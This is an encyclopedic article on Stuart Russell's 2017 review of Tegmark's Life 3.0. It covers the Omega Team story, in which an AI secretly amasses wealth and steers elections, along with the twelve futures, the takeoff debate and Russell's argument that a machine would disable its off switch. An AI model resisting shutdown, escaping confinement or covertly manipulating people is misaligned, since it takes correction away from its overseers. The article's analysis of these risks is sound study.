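# Stuart Russell's 2017 review of Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

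## The review, its author and the book

"Artificial intelligence: The future is superintelligent" is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's review of *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the physicist Max Tegmark. *Nature* published the review on 31 August 2017 (volume 548, pages 520–521), eight days after Knopf released the book in the United States. In the book, Tegmark asks what may happen to people, and to life in general, if machines become more intelligent than humans. In *Nature*'s one-line description, which Kumar (2017) reprinted in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, Russell "weighs up a book on the risks and rewards of the AI revolution". This account of the review is based on sentences quoted in other publications, not on its full text.

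### Reviewer and author in 2017

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was best known as the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, calls the book the field's standard textbook. In August 2016 Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley to work on keeping advanced AI beneficial. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. The funder explained that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI.

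By the time of the review, Russell wanted the field to change direction rather than just add more safety research to its existing work. In the abstract of *Provably beneficial AI*, a Stanford talk that March, Russell (2017) wrote that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required", away from systems that optimise arbitrary objectives and towards systems that will in fact be good for people. He developed the idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

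Tegmark was a cosmologist and physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had only recently turned his research towards AI. He had written an earlier popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe*. He was also co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns on and funds research into large-scale risks from technology, chiefly AI and nuclear weapons.

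### The premise of *Life 3.0*

The book's title comes from a scheme that Tegmark lays out in *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt published in Scientific American. He defines life broadly, as "a process that can retain its complexity and replicate". On this definition, what replicates is information. A bacterium copying its DNA arranges other atoms in the same pattern rather than creating new ones. Tegmark therefore calls an organism's body its hardware. Its software is all the algorithms and knowledge it uses to process what it senses and decide what to do. He then sorts living things by how much of themselves they can design.

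Bacteria are Life 1.0, in which evolution supplies both hardware and software. Many can sense sugar and swim towards it by changing direction if the concentration has dropped over the last couple of seconds. This simple rule is in their DNA from the start rather than learned, and only natural selection, over many generations, can improve it.

Humans are Life 2.0. Evolution still builds the body, but people learn most of their software after birth and partly choose what to learn. Tegmark writes that the connections in a human brain store roughly 100 terabytes, while human DNA stores about one gigabyte, too little for a baby to be born speaking English. Learning is also much faster than evolution. A bacterial species may need many generations to become resistant to an antibiotic, whereas a girl who learns she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once.

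Life 3.0 would design its hardware as well as its software. Nothing on Earth does this yet, although Tegmark admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. He would score mice at 1.1, because they learn but pass little on, and people today at perhaps 2.1, because of pacemakers and artificial knees.

Tegmark uses this classification to make an argument about the present. He claims that every known form of life depends on biological hardware, and that only Life 3.0 could live for a million years or spread through a mostly lifeless cosmos and flourish there "for billions or trillions of years". Life 1.0 appeared about four billion years ago and Life 2.0 about a hundred thousand years ago, and Tegmark reports that many researchers think AI may bring about Life 3.0 within the coming century. If they are right, people now alive will have a say in whether that very long future happens and what it contains.

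The last step also depends on the assumption that early choices about such machines would be hard to reverse. Russell held a similar view. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) quotes a passage in which Russell and a co-author located the danger in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimising process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives.

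Tegmark defines life broadly enough to include machines, so a universe could be full of flourishing life and contain no people. He opens the book with a story about a fictional "Omega Team" and later sets out twelve scenarios, some of which end that way. A reader can accept that present decisions may settle the future of life and still disagree sharply with Tegmark about which of those futures would be good.

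### Superintelligence, control and alignment

A superintelligence is a machine far better than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. It need not be conscious, have a body or wish anyone harm. A chess program is not a superintelligence, however well it plays, because it can do only one task.

The control problem is how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves, especially superintelligent ones. Value alignment means making a machine's objectives match what people want. Russell and Tegmark had helped to draw this distinction, which writers often blur. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) divided the work of making AI reliable into four parts: verification, validity, security and control. They attached a question to three of these: "Did I build the system right?" for verification, "Did I build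 the right system?" for validity, and "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" for control.

They place value alignment under validity, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from Russell's textbook. Suppose the robot is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. Its best strategy is then to dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again, indefinitely. The robot isn't faulty in the ordinary sense, since it does exactly what its designer specified. The designer should have measured how clean the floor was instead of how much dirt the robot collected.

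In this case value alignment has failed but control has not, because the owner can pull the plug. If the machine were capable enough to stop its owner from doing so, control would fail too. Getting the objective right at the outset is also hard when a machine acts across many areas of life. Russell and colleagues ask the reader to imagine writing a mathematical objective that captures an entire body of law. Even a literal version was far beyond anybody's ability in 2015, and they thought it would work badly anyway, because legislators assume that people with shared background values will interpret their laws.

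### What Russell committed himself to

Russell wrote in *Nature* that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly with the premise of Life 3.0". He summarised the premise as being that life may or may not spread through the universe, and flourish for the enormous spans of time Tegmark had named, because of decisions people make now. He called this "a possibility both seductive and overwhelming".

Russell accepts that the stakes could be as large as Tegmark says and that present choices could affect them. He gives no date for superintelligence and picks none of Tegmark's futures as likely or desirable. His phrase "unlikely to disagree strongly" applies only to the book's premise, and it leaves room for a good deal of milder disagreement.

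The American publisher's page for Tegmark's book quotes Russell's overall judgement. He calls *Life 3.0* "far from the last word on AI and the future", but credits it with "a fascinating glimpse of the hard thinking required". The first phrase means that he did not think Tegmark had settled the book's questions. "Glimpse" is measured praise, but the second phrase also implies that the questions are real and that most of the thinking is still to be done. Many AI researchers in 2017 would not have accepted that.

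Penguin's Australian page for the paperback of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2018) quotes a third fragment of the review, "Fascinating ... for sheer science fun, it's hard to beat". The ellipsis is the publisher's, and "Fascinating" may come from the "fascinating glimpse" in the other sentence. The rest is praise for the book as entertainment.

Publishers choose quotations to sell books. If Russell spent a column on errors or weak arguments, none of it would appear on a sales page, so the absence of detailed criticism from these fragments is no evidence that he had none. The inclusion of "far from the last word" is mildly informative, because the sentence was presumably among the most quotable in the review and it still contained a reservation.

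### How close the two men were

By the time of the review, Russell and Tegmark had been allies for at least three years. In the spring of 2014 they and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article for The Independent prompted by a Johnny Depp film. The four argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. They added that who controls AI matters in the short term, but that the later question is "whether it can be controlled at all". Moss (2014), announcing the article at Cambridge, noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all on the advisory board of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

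The research priorities paper followed in 2015. It grew out of a conference that Tegmark's institute held in Puerto Rico, and it formed the basis of an open letter that drew nearly 7,000 signatures. By 2016, as Conn mentions, Russell was also on the institute's Science Advisory Board.

The Future of Life Institute, whose president was Tegmark, also funded Russell's work. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced plans to award about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project to 37 research teams. The institute's grant record, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, lists a recommended $342,727 for a project that Russell led. The institute was also one of the smaller funders of his Berkeley centre. According to its *2017 Annual Report*, most of the $2 million it spent that year went to the 37 teams, mainly as second instalments on three-year projects.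 Russell's project was therefore probably still receiving the institute's money in the year he reviewed Tegmark's book.

That January the Future of Life Institute had gathered 146 people at Asilomar, in California, for a conference on beneficial AI. According to the institute's schedule, Tegmark gave the welcome on the first morning and Russell spoke in the same session. Tegmark also chaired a panel on superintelligence, and the institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) names the nine panellists: Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers, Sam Harris, Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil, Musk, Russell, Bart Selman and Jaan Tallinn. Penguin's page for the paperback includes praise from six of the nine, including Russell. It also includes an endorsement from Hawking, which is a slightly longer version of the closing sentence of the 2014 article. Russell and the institute later made *Slaughterbots*, a short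 film against autonomous weapons, and released it less than three months after the review.

Russell's ties to Tegmark greatly lower the value of his praise for the book's premise. He had put his name to much the same claim alongside Tegmark in 2014, so his agreement in 2017 is not a second, independent opinion. Still, he would very likely have accepted the same premise from a stranger. He had published on how a machine might infer what people want as early as 1998, long before the institute existed, and by 2017 he had built a research centre around the dangers of getting machines' objectives wrong.

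The warmer phrases, about fascination and fun, should be given less weight, since they express a colleague's taste and a publisher selected them. The reservation that the book is far from the last word should be given more, because friendship would have discouraged Russell from expressing it. Even so, it would have been easy for Tegmark to accept, since he had written the book to start a conversation and, as *The Times*'s reviewer observed, was "not personally wedded to any of these ideas". None of the quoted sentences addresses whether Tegmark, a physicist, got the computer science right, which is where Russell's opinion as a textbook author would have been most valuable.

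A more distant reviewer with the same knowledge would have been hard to find. The four scientists who wrote in *The Independent* in 2014 complained that little serious research on these risks was being done outside a handful of non-profit institutes, and Tegmark ran one of the four they named. Informed sceptics were easier to find. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer reported that many computer scientists "fiercely" resisted the idea of a superintelligence running amok. One of them might have tested the premise in *Nature*, which Russell, by his own account, was unlikely to do.

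## The book's scenarios of superintelligence and how reviewers judged them

*Life 3.0* opens with a short story in which a machine goes from slightly below human level at programming AI to far above it within a day. Tegmark asks readers whether anything like this could really happen, and much of the dispute about the book concerns this story.

### The Omega Team

In the version Nautilus printed as *The Last Invention of Man*, the Omega Team is a secretive group inside a technology company. Its AI, Prometheus, is worse than people at many things, but the team has pushed to make it extraordinary at programming AI systems. The team chose that skill because of an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every such activity could design better machines, which could design still better ones.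 He called the resulting rapid growth in ability an "intelligence explosion".

The team launches Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday. Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI, but so much faster that it does thousands of person-years of work in the time they take to drink a Red Bull. It finishes its first redesign by 10 a.m., but the new version is still below human level. Version 5.0, which starts at 2 p.m., far exceeds the team's benchmarks.

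That night the team starts making money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Version 10.0 can do about half the kinds of task acceptably, and the team earns more than $2 for each dollar it spends renting Amazon's computers. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. Growth stops at about $1 million a day, the most the team can earn there without attracting attention. Computer games seem the obvious next product, and the team imagines turning $1 million into $250 million in about a week, but it drops the idea because it can't be sure of keeping control of Prometheus's software on customers' machines.

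The team turns to films, which seem safer. Prometheus finishes an animated film by Sunday night, spending most of that day's million dollars, and the team opens a streaming site the following Friday. The site brings in $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix after two months and brings in more than $100 million a day after three.

Progress then slows because it depends on people. Prometheus writes research reports for scientists and engineers who don't know where the ideas come from, and within two years they are making better computer hardware than has ever existed. Companies that the team secretly owns sell new batteries, solar panels and drugs, and over the following years robots replace most workers in farming, manufacturing and transport. The team also runs free news channels at a loss. The channels first win people's trust, then begin to persuade them about two years after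 the launch of Prometheus. Parties that favour tax cuts, free trade and open borders win one election after another, national governments shrink, and an alliance of the team's companies takes over their services. Tegmark explains that voters go along with this because the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the team could win them over with a modest fraction of its profits. At the end a single power runs the planet, and the reader doesn't learn what it plans to do.

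### What the story assumes

For the story to work, AI must become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and the improvement must take days rather than years. One team must be so far ahead that nobody else can compete, and that team must keep control of a machine much cleverer than its members.

Any of these could be true without the others. AI could speed up AI research for decades without an intelligence explosion, and several companies could go through a very fast takeoff within weeks of one another. Tegmark does connect speed with having a single winner, because rivals would have no time to copy the leader's technology during a fast takeoff but would catch up during one that took decades.

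The assumption Tegmark himself believes least is that the Omegas can control Prometheus. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet and give up whole markets because they don't know how its goals will change as it improves. These precautions work in the story, but Leonardo Impett, reviewing the book in New Left Review, reports that Tegmark thinks Prometheus would eventually escape. Russell, too, doubted that people could reliably confine a superintelligence.

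### Robin Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson made the most detailed case against the takeoff in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. ("Foom" is slang for an AI very quickly redesigning its own software.) Hanson argues that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually had modest leads. Tegmark concedes that progress in AI has looked fairly steady to him. Hanson thinks a 350-page book that expects a break with this pattern should argue for it at length, and that Tegmark hardly does.

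Hanson thinks the story depends on an undiscovered design, simple and general, that makes a computer better at abstract thinking before it is good at any particular job. The computer would then learn particular jobs with little data or hardware. People don't learn this way. Students mostly acquire specific skills, and many can't apply what they heard in a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. The nearest precedent Hanson can find is when humans became able to talk, reason and copy one another, after which they needed roughly a million years to take over the planet.

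Hanson quotes the reasons that Tegmark does give. Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build a human-level mind than the brain, because evolution needed a design that could assemble, repair and reproduce itself while using little energy. That is a decent reason to think engineers needn't copy the brain, but not to expect that they will find the alternative suddenly or that only one team will find it. Tegmark is right that nobody could catch a team that improved fast enough, but Hanson doubts that any team would improve that fast. Tegmark also cites a long historical trend towards coordination over larger distances, but the trend is slow and could as easily lead to treaties as to one machine in charge.

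Tegmark has a better argument about a world with several superintelligences. He expects it to be unstable, because whoever believed they had the strongest machine would be tempted to strike first. This argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but it assumes that AIs and their owners would behave more like rival empires than rival firms. Hanson sees little sign of that in comparable systems so far.

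Hanson is right that the book doesn't show a sudden, single-team takeoff to be likely, but he overstates how much Tegmark's case depends on one. Hanson summarises the message as probable extinction unless people quickly solve ethics and computer security. Yet in the passages he quotes, Tegmark acknowledges "a major controversy" over both the speed of a takeoff and whether it would produce a single winner. Tegmark spends the rest of that chapter on slower takeoffs and outcomes without a single winner. In an interview that Davey (2017) published as *Transcript*, he defended early safety research on the ground that some answers needed in 30 years might take 30 years to find, which also applies to a slow takeoff.

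Tegmark and Hanson also disagree about whether people can rely on learning from mistakes. Tegmark argues that people made fire safe by repeatedly getting it wrong and then inventing the fire extinguisher, but that this method fails once a single accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits. Hanson doubts that there is any such general trend, and thinks excessive precaution has arguably killed nuclear power. If AI improves over decades, small failures will probably come before large ones and people can learn from them, as Hanson would expect, but they can't if it improves over a weekend.

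### The takeoff assumptions in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Faster coding does not necessarily mean faster progress in AI, however, because researchers also have to choose what to try and wait for the results.

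The best public evidence on progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 of its employees. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the central finding.

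Google DeepMind also credits AI with part of its recent progress. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term to mean AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu's account of his own company's work is weaker evidence than an outside assessment like METR's.

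Even the pace METR estimates is far slower than the story's. Doubling the pace means fitting a year's progress into six months, while Prometheus redesigned itself four times in five hours. The assumption of a single winner also looks weak for now, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind are both using AI to help build new models. Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it thinks its rivals are close enough to use it. But companies keep their strongest models unreleased for a time, so a private lead could be larger than the public one.

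On speed and the number of competitors, events so far look more like Hanson's picture than Tegmark's. But Tegmark places the break at the point where machines can do AI design themselves, and they haven't fully reached it, so gradual progress up to that point is weak evidence about what happens beyond it. METR's tests of November 2026 included research work that relies heavily on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI has done much better on tasks with checkable answers. METR's original chart showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, and Newsroom America reports that the November update found some abilities still growing exponentially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards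 Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

### Twelve futures

Tegmark's twelve long-run scenarios describe what might happen afterwards, including the possibility that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. The table groups them by who ends up with power, using the one-line summaries from *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). Cyborgs are people merged with machines, and uploads are human minds running on computers.

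| Superintelligence | Who holds power | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | People | Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its technology and wealth for good or ill. |
| Built | People, within one limit | Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes as little as it can while preventing anyone from building another. |
| Built | No single ruler | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist because of property rights. |
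| Built | A machine | Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. |
| Built | A machine | Protector god | A hidden AI promotes human happiness and lets people feel in charge. |
| Built | A machine | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals. |
| Built | Machines | Conquerors | AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. |
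| Built | Machines | Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy children. |
| Not built | People | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live without property, on a guaranteed income. |
| Not built | A human-led state | 1984 | A surveillance state bans certain AI research. |
| Not built | People | Reversion | Society returns to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. |
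| Not built | Nobody | Self-destruction | Humanity destroys itself by other means first. |

The Omega story, up to the point where it ends, is a version of the enslaved god scenario. That is the only one of the eight futures with superintelligence in which people are fully in charge, and it depends on the kind of confinement Tegmark expects to fail eventually.

Tegmark does not choose among the twelve scenarios. In the interview that Davey published, he compared society to a student who, asked where she wants to be in 20 years, can only list the accidents and illnesses she might suffer. He wanted readers to describe a future they would like and then plan around its pitfalls. Rose (2017), in *When Machines Run Amok*, the *Wall Street Journal*'s review, objected that Tegmark made the exercise seem "divorced from reality" by neither refuting nor championing most of these futures. The complaint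 has some force even if one reads the scenarios as options rather than forecasts, because people can only choose a future that someone knows how to bring about. The protector god scenario, for example, is an option only if someone knows how to build a machine whose goal is to fill that role.

### Getting a machine to share people's goals

Tegmark divides that task into three problems. A machine must learn people's goals, adopt them as its own, and retain them as it becomes more intelligent. Learning is not enough, since a machine could understand what people want and have no inclination to provide it. Learning and adopting together amount to value alignment.

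Goal retention is a separate worry because a self-improving machine keeps changing. Tegmark compares such a machine to a child who loves Lego and later gets bored with it, and he doesn't want machines to lose interest in helping people the same way. He sees hints that more intelligent beings may be more prone to change their goals. He says a self-improving AI guaranteed to keep human-friendly goals may be possible, but "we don't yet know how to build one".

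Solving all three would still leave open whose goals the machine should have. Tegmark asked in the interview whether they should be Donald Trump's, Hillary Clinton's or those of ISIS, and said that the decision shouldn't be left to "tech nerds" like himself. He argues in the book that people must settle both this ethical question and the technical one before anyone develops a superintelligence. The Omegas settle neither, relying instead on confinement and letting a handful of employees decide for everyone.

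### The other reviews

Most reviewers enjoyed the book but were less convinced by it. In *Science*, the computer scientist Haym Hirsh called it "original, accessible, and provocative" and recommended it mainly as a companion to other books on AI, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This is close to the verdict of Russell, who found the book a fascinating glimpse but far from the last word. Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* describes the reviews in *Science* and *Nature* as positive, which is modest independent evidence that Russell's review, the one in *Nature*, was favourable overall. Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, found Tegmark's warning persuasive but complained that he admired Elon Musk too much and plugged the Future of Life Institute too often.

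Impett was much harsher, calling *Life 3.0* "a blunderbuss of a book" in New Left Review. He complained that it gave more detail on the Milky Way than on machine learning, and that Tegmark had no patience for the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence. Tegmark argues that any computation can run on any suitable hardware, and concludes that an intelligence needs an internet connection but no body. Impett accepts the first claim but denies that the second follows, since a machine might need to touch and handle things to understand the world. He is right that it doesn't follow, but later evidence counts against his doubt as a prediction about intellectual work, because models that learned mostly from text and other digital data now write most of the leading companies' code.

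*Publishers Weekly* called *Life 3.0* an "exhilarating, demoralizing primer" and objected that its call for strong controls "sits awkwardly" beside its admission that controlling such machines will be almost impossible. Penguin Random House's page for the book quotes "exhilarating" from this review but omits "demoralizing" and the objection. It also omits the *Wall Street Journal*'s phrase "divorced from reality". The page may have left out criticism from Russell's review too.

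Tegmark has a partial answer to *Publishers Weekly*. If control is very difficult, people should start working on it early, and he puts more hope in giving machines the right goals than in restraining machines that have the wrong ones. But if control is almost impossible and nobody can guarantee the goals either, the natural conclusion is that people should not build a superintelligence. Only four of his twelve futures have no superintelligence, and in one of those humanity goes extinct.

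## Why Russell thought superintelligent machines could escape human control

In 2017 Russell thought a superintelligence would be difficult to control because of how researchers designed AI, but he thought they could design it differently. He did not conclude that people should refrain from building one. He made the argument briefly in his slides for the Asilomar conference that January, and more fully in an essay published the same year, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. He dismissed the idea of machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil as "vanishingly unlikely".

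Russell's argument has four premises: machines will come to make better decisions than people do, they will pursue the objectives people give them, people will state those objectives badly, and almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on.

### The premises and where people deny them

In the slides, Russell used "better decisions" to mean decisions that take more information into account and look further ahead. Machines already make such decisions in some games, but the premise holds only if that skill extends to the world at large. Russell explained how it might in a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). A Go player sees the whole board, knows every rule and has a couple of hundred legal moves. A person has about 600 muscles, each of which could in principle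 act ten times a second, so a plan lasting years contains trillions of tiny actions. Much of the world is also hidden, and people have to learn its rules as they go. Russell thought that if researchers removed Go's simplifications one by one, and could solve the problem each removal raised, they would move towards machines that outperform people generally.

Russell agreed with Pinker that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine could have more of, but he thought machines could still escape human control. Chimpanzees are probably better than people at remembering strings of digits, yet people decide whether chimpanzees survive. Russell's argument seems right, because a machine would need to be better only at the things that give one party power over another.

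Russell compared people who said that human-level AI was impossible to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. He also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a technology is impossible, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is possible.

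The premise about objectives describes what Russell later called the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Economics, statistics and control theory also take objectives as given. But plenty of software has no objective in this sense, and it is unclear whether language models do. Developers first train them to predict the next word, and nobody specifies a goal for each conversation. In a 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell argued that such models probably acquire goals anyway, because they imitate people who speak and write to get things. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which kept urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife after Roose had asked for advice on buying a rake. Russell conceded that there could be other explanations. If he was right, control is harder than he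 supposed in 2017, because nobody chose the goals or knows what they are.

Russell relied on the mathematician Norbert Wiener for the premise that people state objectives badly. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who can't interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, is the older example. Russell expected even small omissions from an objective to do great harm, because a powerful optimiser will sacrifice anything its objective leaves out for a little more of what the objective includes. If a machine can divide 100 units of energy between two uses and its objective counts only one of them, it will put all 100 units there, however much people care about the other. Russell observed that nobody would think to put the colour of the sky on a list of human values, but many people would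 be upset if a machine changed it.

Pinker found this premise absurd. He said engineers don't design a car only to reach its destination quickly; they also fit brakes and a catalytic converter, and they test a system before trusting it. Russell replied that any number of goals still combine into one ranking of possible futures, and that a ranking based on a thousand factors may omit a million others. He doubted that testing would find the gaps. Intel, for example, tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an arithmetic bug.

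His best evidence was an exchange with Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook. LeCun told him that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun said that Facebook had given that up years earlier because it was the incorrect objective. So a sophisticated company had made the mistake that Pinker thought engineers needed no warning about. Facebook noticed and changed course, which is harder to do if the machine can resist.

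The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine would have reason to resist being switched off, because staying in operation is an instrumental goal, one that helps with almost any other goal. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee, its owner will switch it off beforehand with probability *p*, and disabling the switch lowers the robot's score by *c*. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it disables it, so the robot does better by disabling the switch whenever *c* is smaller than *p*.

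A robot doesn't need to fear death to interfere with its off switch, but it does have to know about the switch, foresee that someone may use it and be able to interfere. Pinker pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, but an iPhone doesn't plan. He also mentioned the bee, which dies when it stings to defend the colony. A planner with a bee's priorities would value its survival only as a means to that end, so it would die to defend the colony but avoid dying for anything less. The argument also assumes a fixed objective, and Russell's proposed remedy was a machine that is unsure what people want.

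If all four premises hold, people could face a machine that is more capable than they are, has a flawed objective and has a reason to stop them from correcting it. But Russell told Pinker that he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings, after which people would either fix the design or severely restrict further development.

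### Objections from other researchers

Many AI researchers thought it was too soon to worry. Russell answered that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2066, nobody would call it too soon to prepare. He is right about the principle, but an asteroid is easier to prepare for. Astronomers would know what was coming and what would count as deflecting it, whereas nobody in 2017 knew what a superintelligent machine would look like, so early research might easily have dealt with the wrong kind. Pinker also objected that clever people who work on hypothetical machines are not working on climate change or pandemics. Neither point justifies doing nothing, but both are stronger objections to Russell's wish to reorient the whole field than to funding some early research.

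The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell objected in a 2019 magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This answers Ng's suggestion that the danger will never arise, but it doesn't establish that the danger would be hard to manage. Real settlers would go in small groups, and the lack of air would become obvious long before billions had left. Russell's analogy works only if AI gives people no comparable trial run, which Tegmark and Hanson also disagreed about.

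According to Russell, the most common response was that people can always switch the machine off. Alan Turing had raised this possibility in 1951 without much confidence in it. Russell dismissed the idea in his slides, writing "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that". In the 2019 article, he wrote that people could no more switch off such a machine than beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

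Russell's answer works for a machine that can already act widely in the world, but it is weak for one that can't. Go players start on equal terms, whereas people start with control of the electricity, the buildings and the computers, and they decide how much of it to hand over. A machine that anticipates the off-switch still needs some way to stop people from using it.

Russell gave a better answer in the debate with Pinker, though he was making a different point there. Borrowing an idea from the inventor Danny Hillis, he described the fossil fuel industry as if it were an AI maximising a badly chosen objective. People pointed out the danger a century ago, he said, and the industry outwitted them. Pinker had a simpler explanation, that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Even on Pinker's account, people can fail to stop something harmful because they depend on it,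 and the same could happen with a machine whose off-switch worked.

Russell took confinement seriously but doubted it would work. Bostrom had considered "oracle AI", in which people seal a machine behind a firewall and use it only to answer questions. Russell objected that nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, and that this approach would also mean giving up superintelligent robots. He was equally doubtful about rules restricting what a machine may do. He compared writing them to writing tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent.

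Relying on a firewall alone would therefore be reckless, but an imperfect one could still delay an escape or expose an attempt. The bigger problem is that an oracle can influence the world even if the firewall holds, because it is useful only if people act on its answers. Tighter confinement also costs more, as the Omega Team found when it gave up whole markets to keep Prometheus contained.

### Whether such a machine would be intelligent

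In a 2019 *Nature* review, *Raging robots, hapless humans*, the ethicist David Leslie praised Russell's own book, *Human Compatible*, for its attention to ethics and to present misuses of AI, but called its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Leslie objected that Russell reduced intelligence to skill in achieving objectives and then illustrated superintelligence with machines that behave idiotically: a household robot that cooks the family cat, and a medical system that gives everybody tumours in order to find a cure for cancer.

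Russell could answer this objection with a distinction he had drawn in 2017. AI research, he wrote, had produced systems "better at making decisions", which is "not the same as making better decisions". A machine is better at making decisions if it predicts accurately and picks whatever best serves its objective. Whether its decisions are better for people depends on what that objective is. With the wrong one, even a flawless optimiser can do things that any ordinary person would find stupid. If Leslie prefers to reserve the word "intelligent" for machines that also have sensible aims, a machine with the wrong objective needs another name but is just as dangerous. Russell himself dropped the word when arguing against Pinker and talked about a "superoptimizer" instead.

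Leslie's complaint is stronger against the cat example than against the tumour example. In the 2017 essay, the robot cooks the cat because it does not realise that the animal's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. A more intelligent robot would know this. Russell was discussing ordinary domestic robots there, and their makers' commercial reason to get human values right, so the example has little bearing on superintelligence. The medical system, however, could know that people don't want tumours and give that no weight. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that it might well understand, but that the trouble would be none of its concern. For the same reason, Tegmark distinguished between learning people's goals and adopting them.

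### What Russell expected in 2017

Leslie also doubted that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Russell thought it would, but not soon. He wrote in 2017 that researchers were "still far from human-level AI" and that giving a precise date would be foolhardy. In 2020 he was reasonably confident that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century, which he said was later than most experts expected.

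In one of his nearer-term forecasts, Russell expected that within a decade systems would probably be able to absorb, combine and answer questions about the sum of human knowledge. This came true early. In 2023 he told the World Economic Forum that language models had read "pretty much everything the human race has ever written", although they still made things up.

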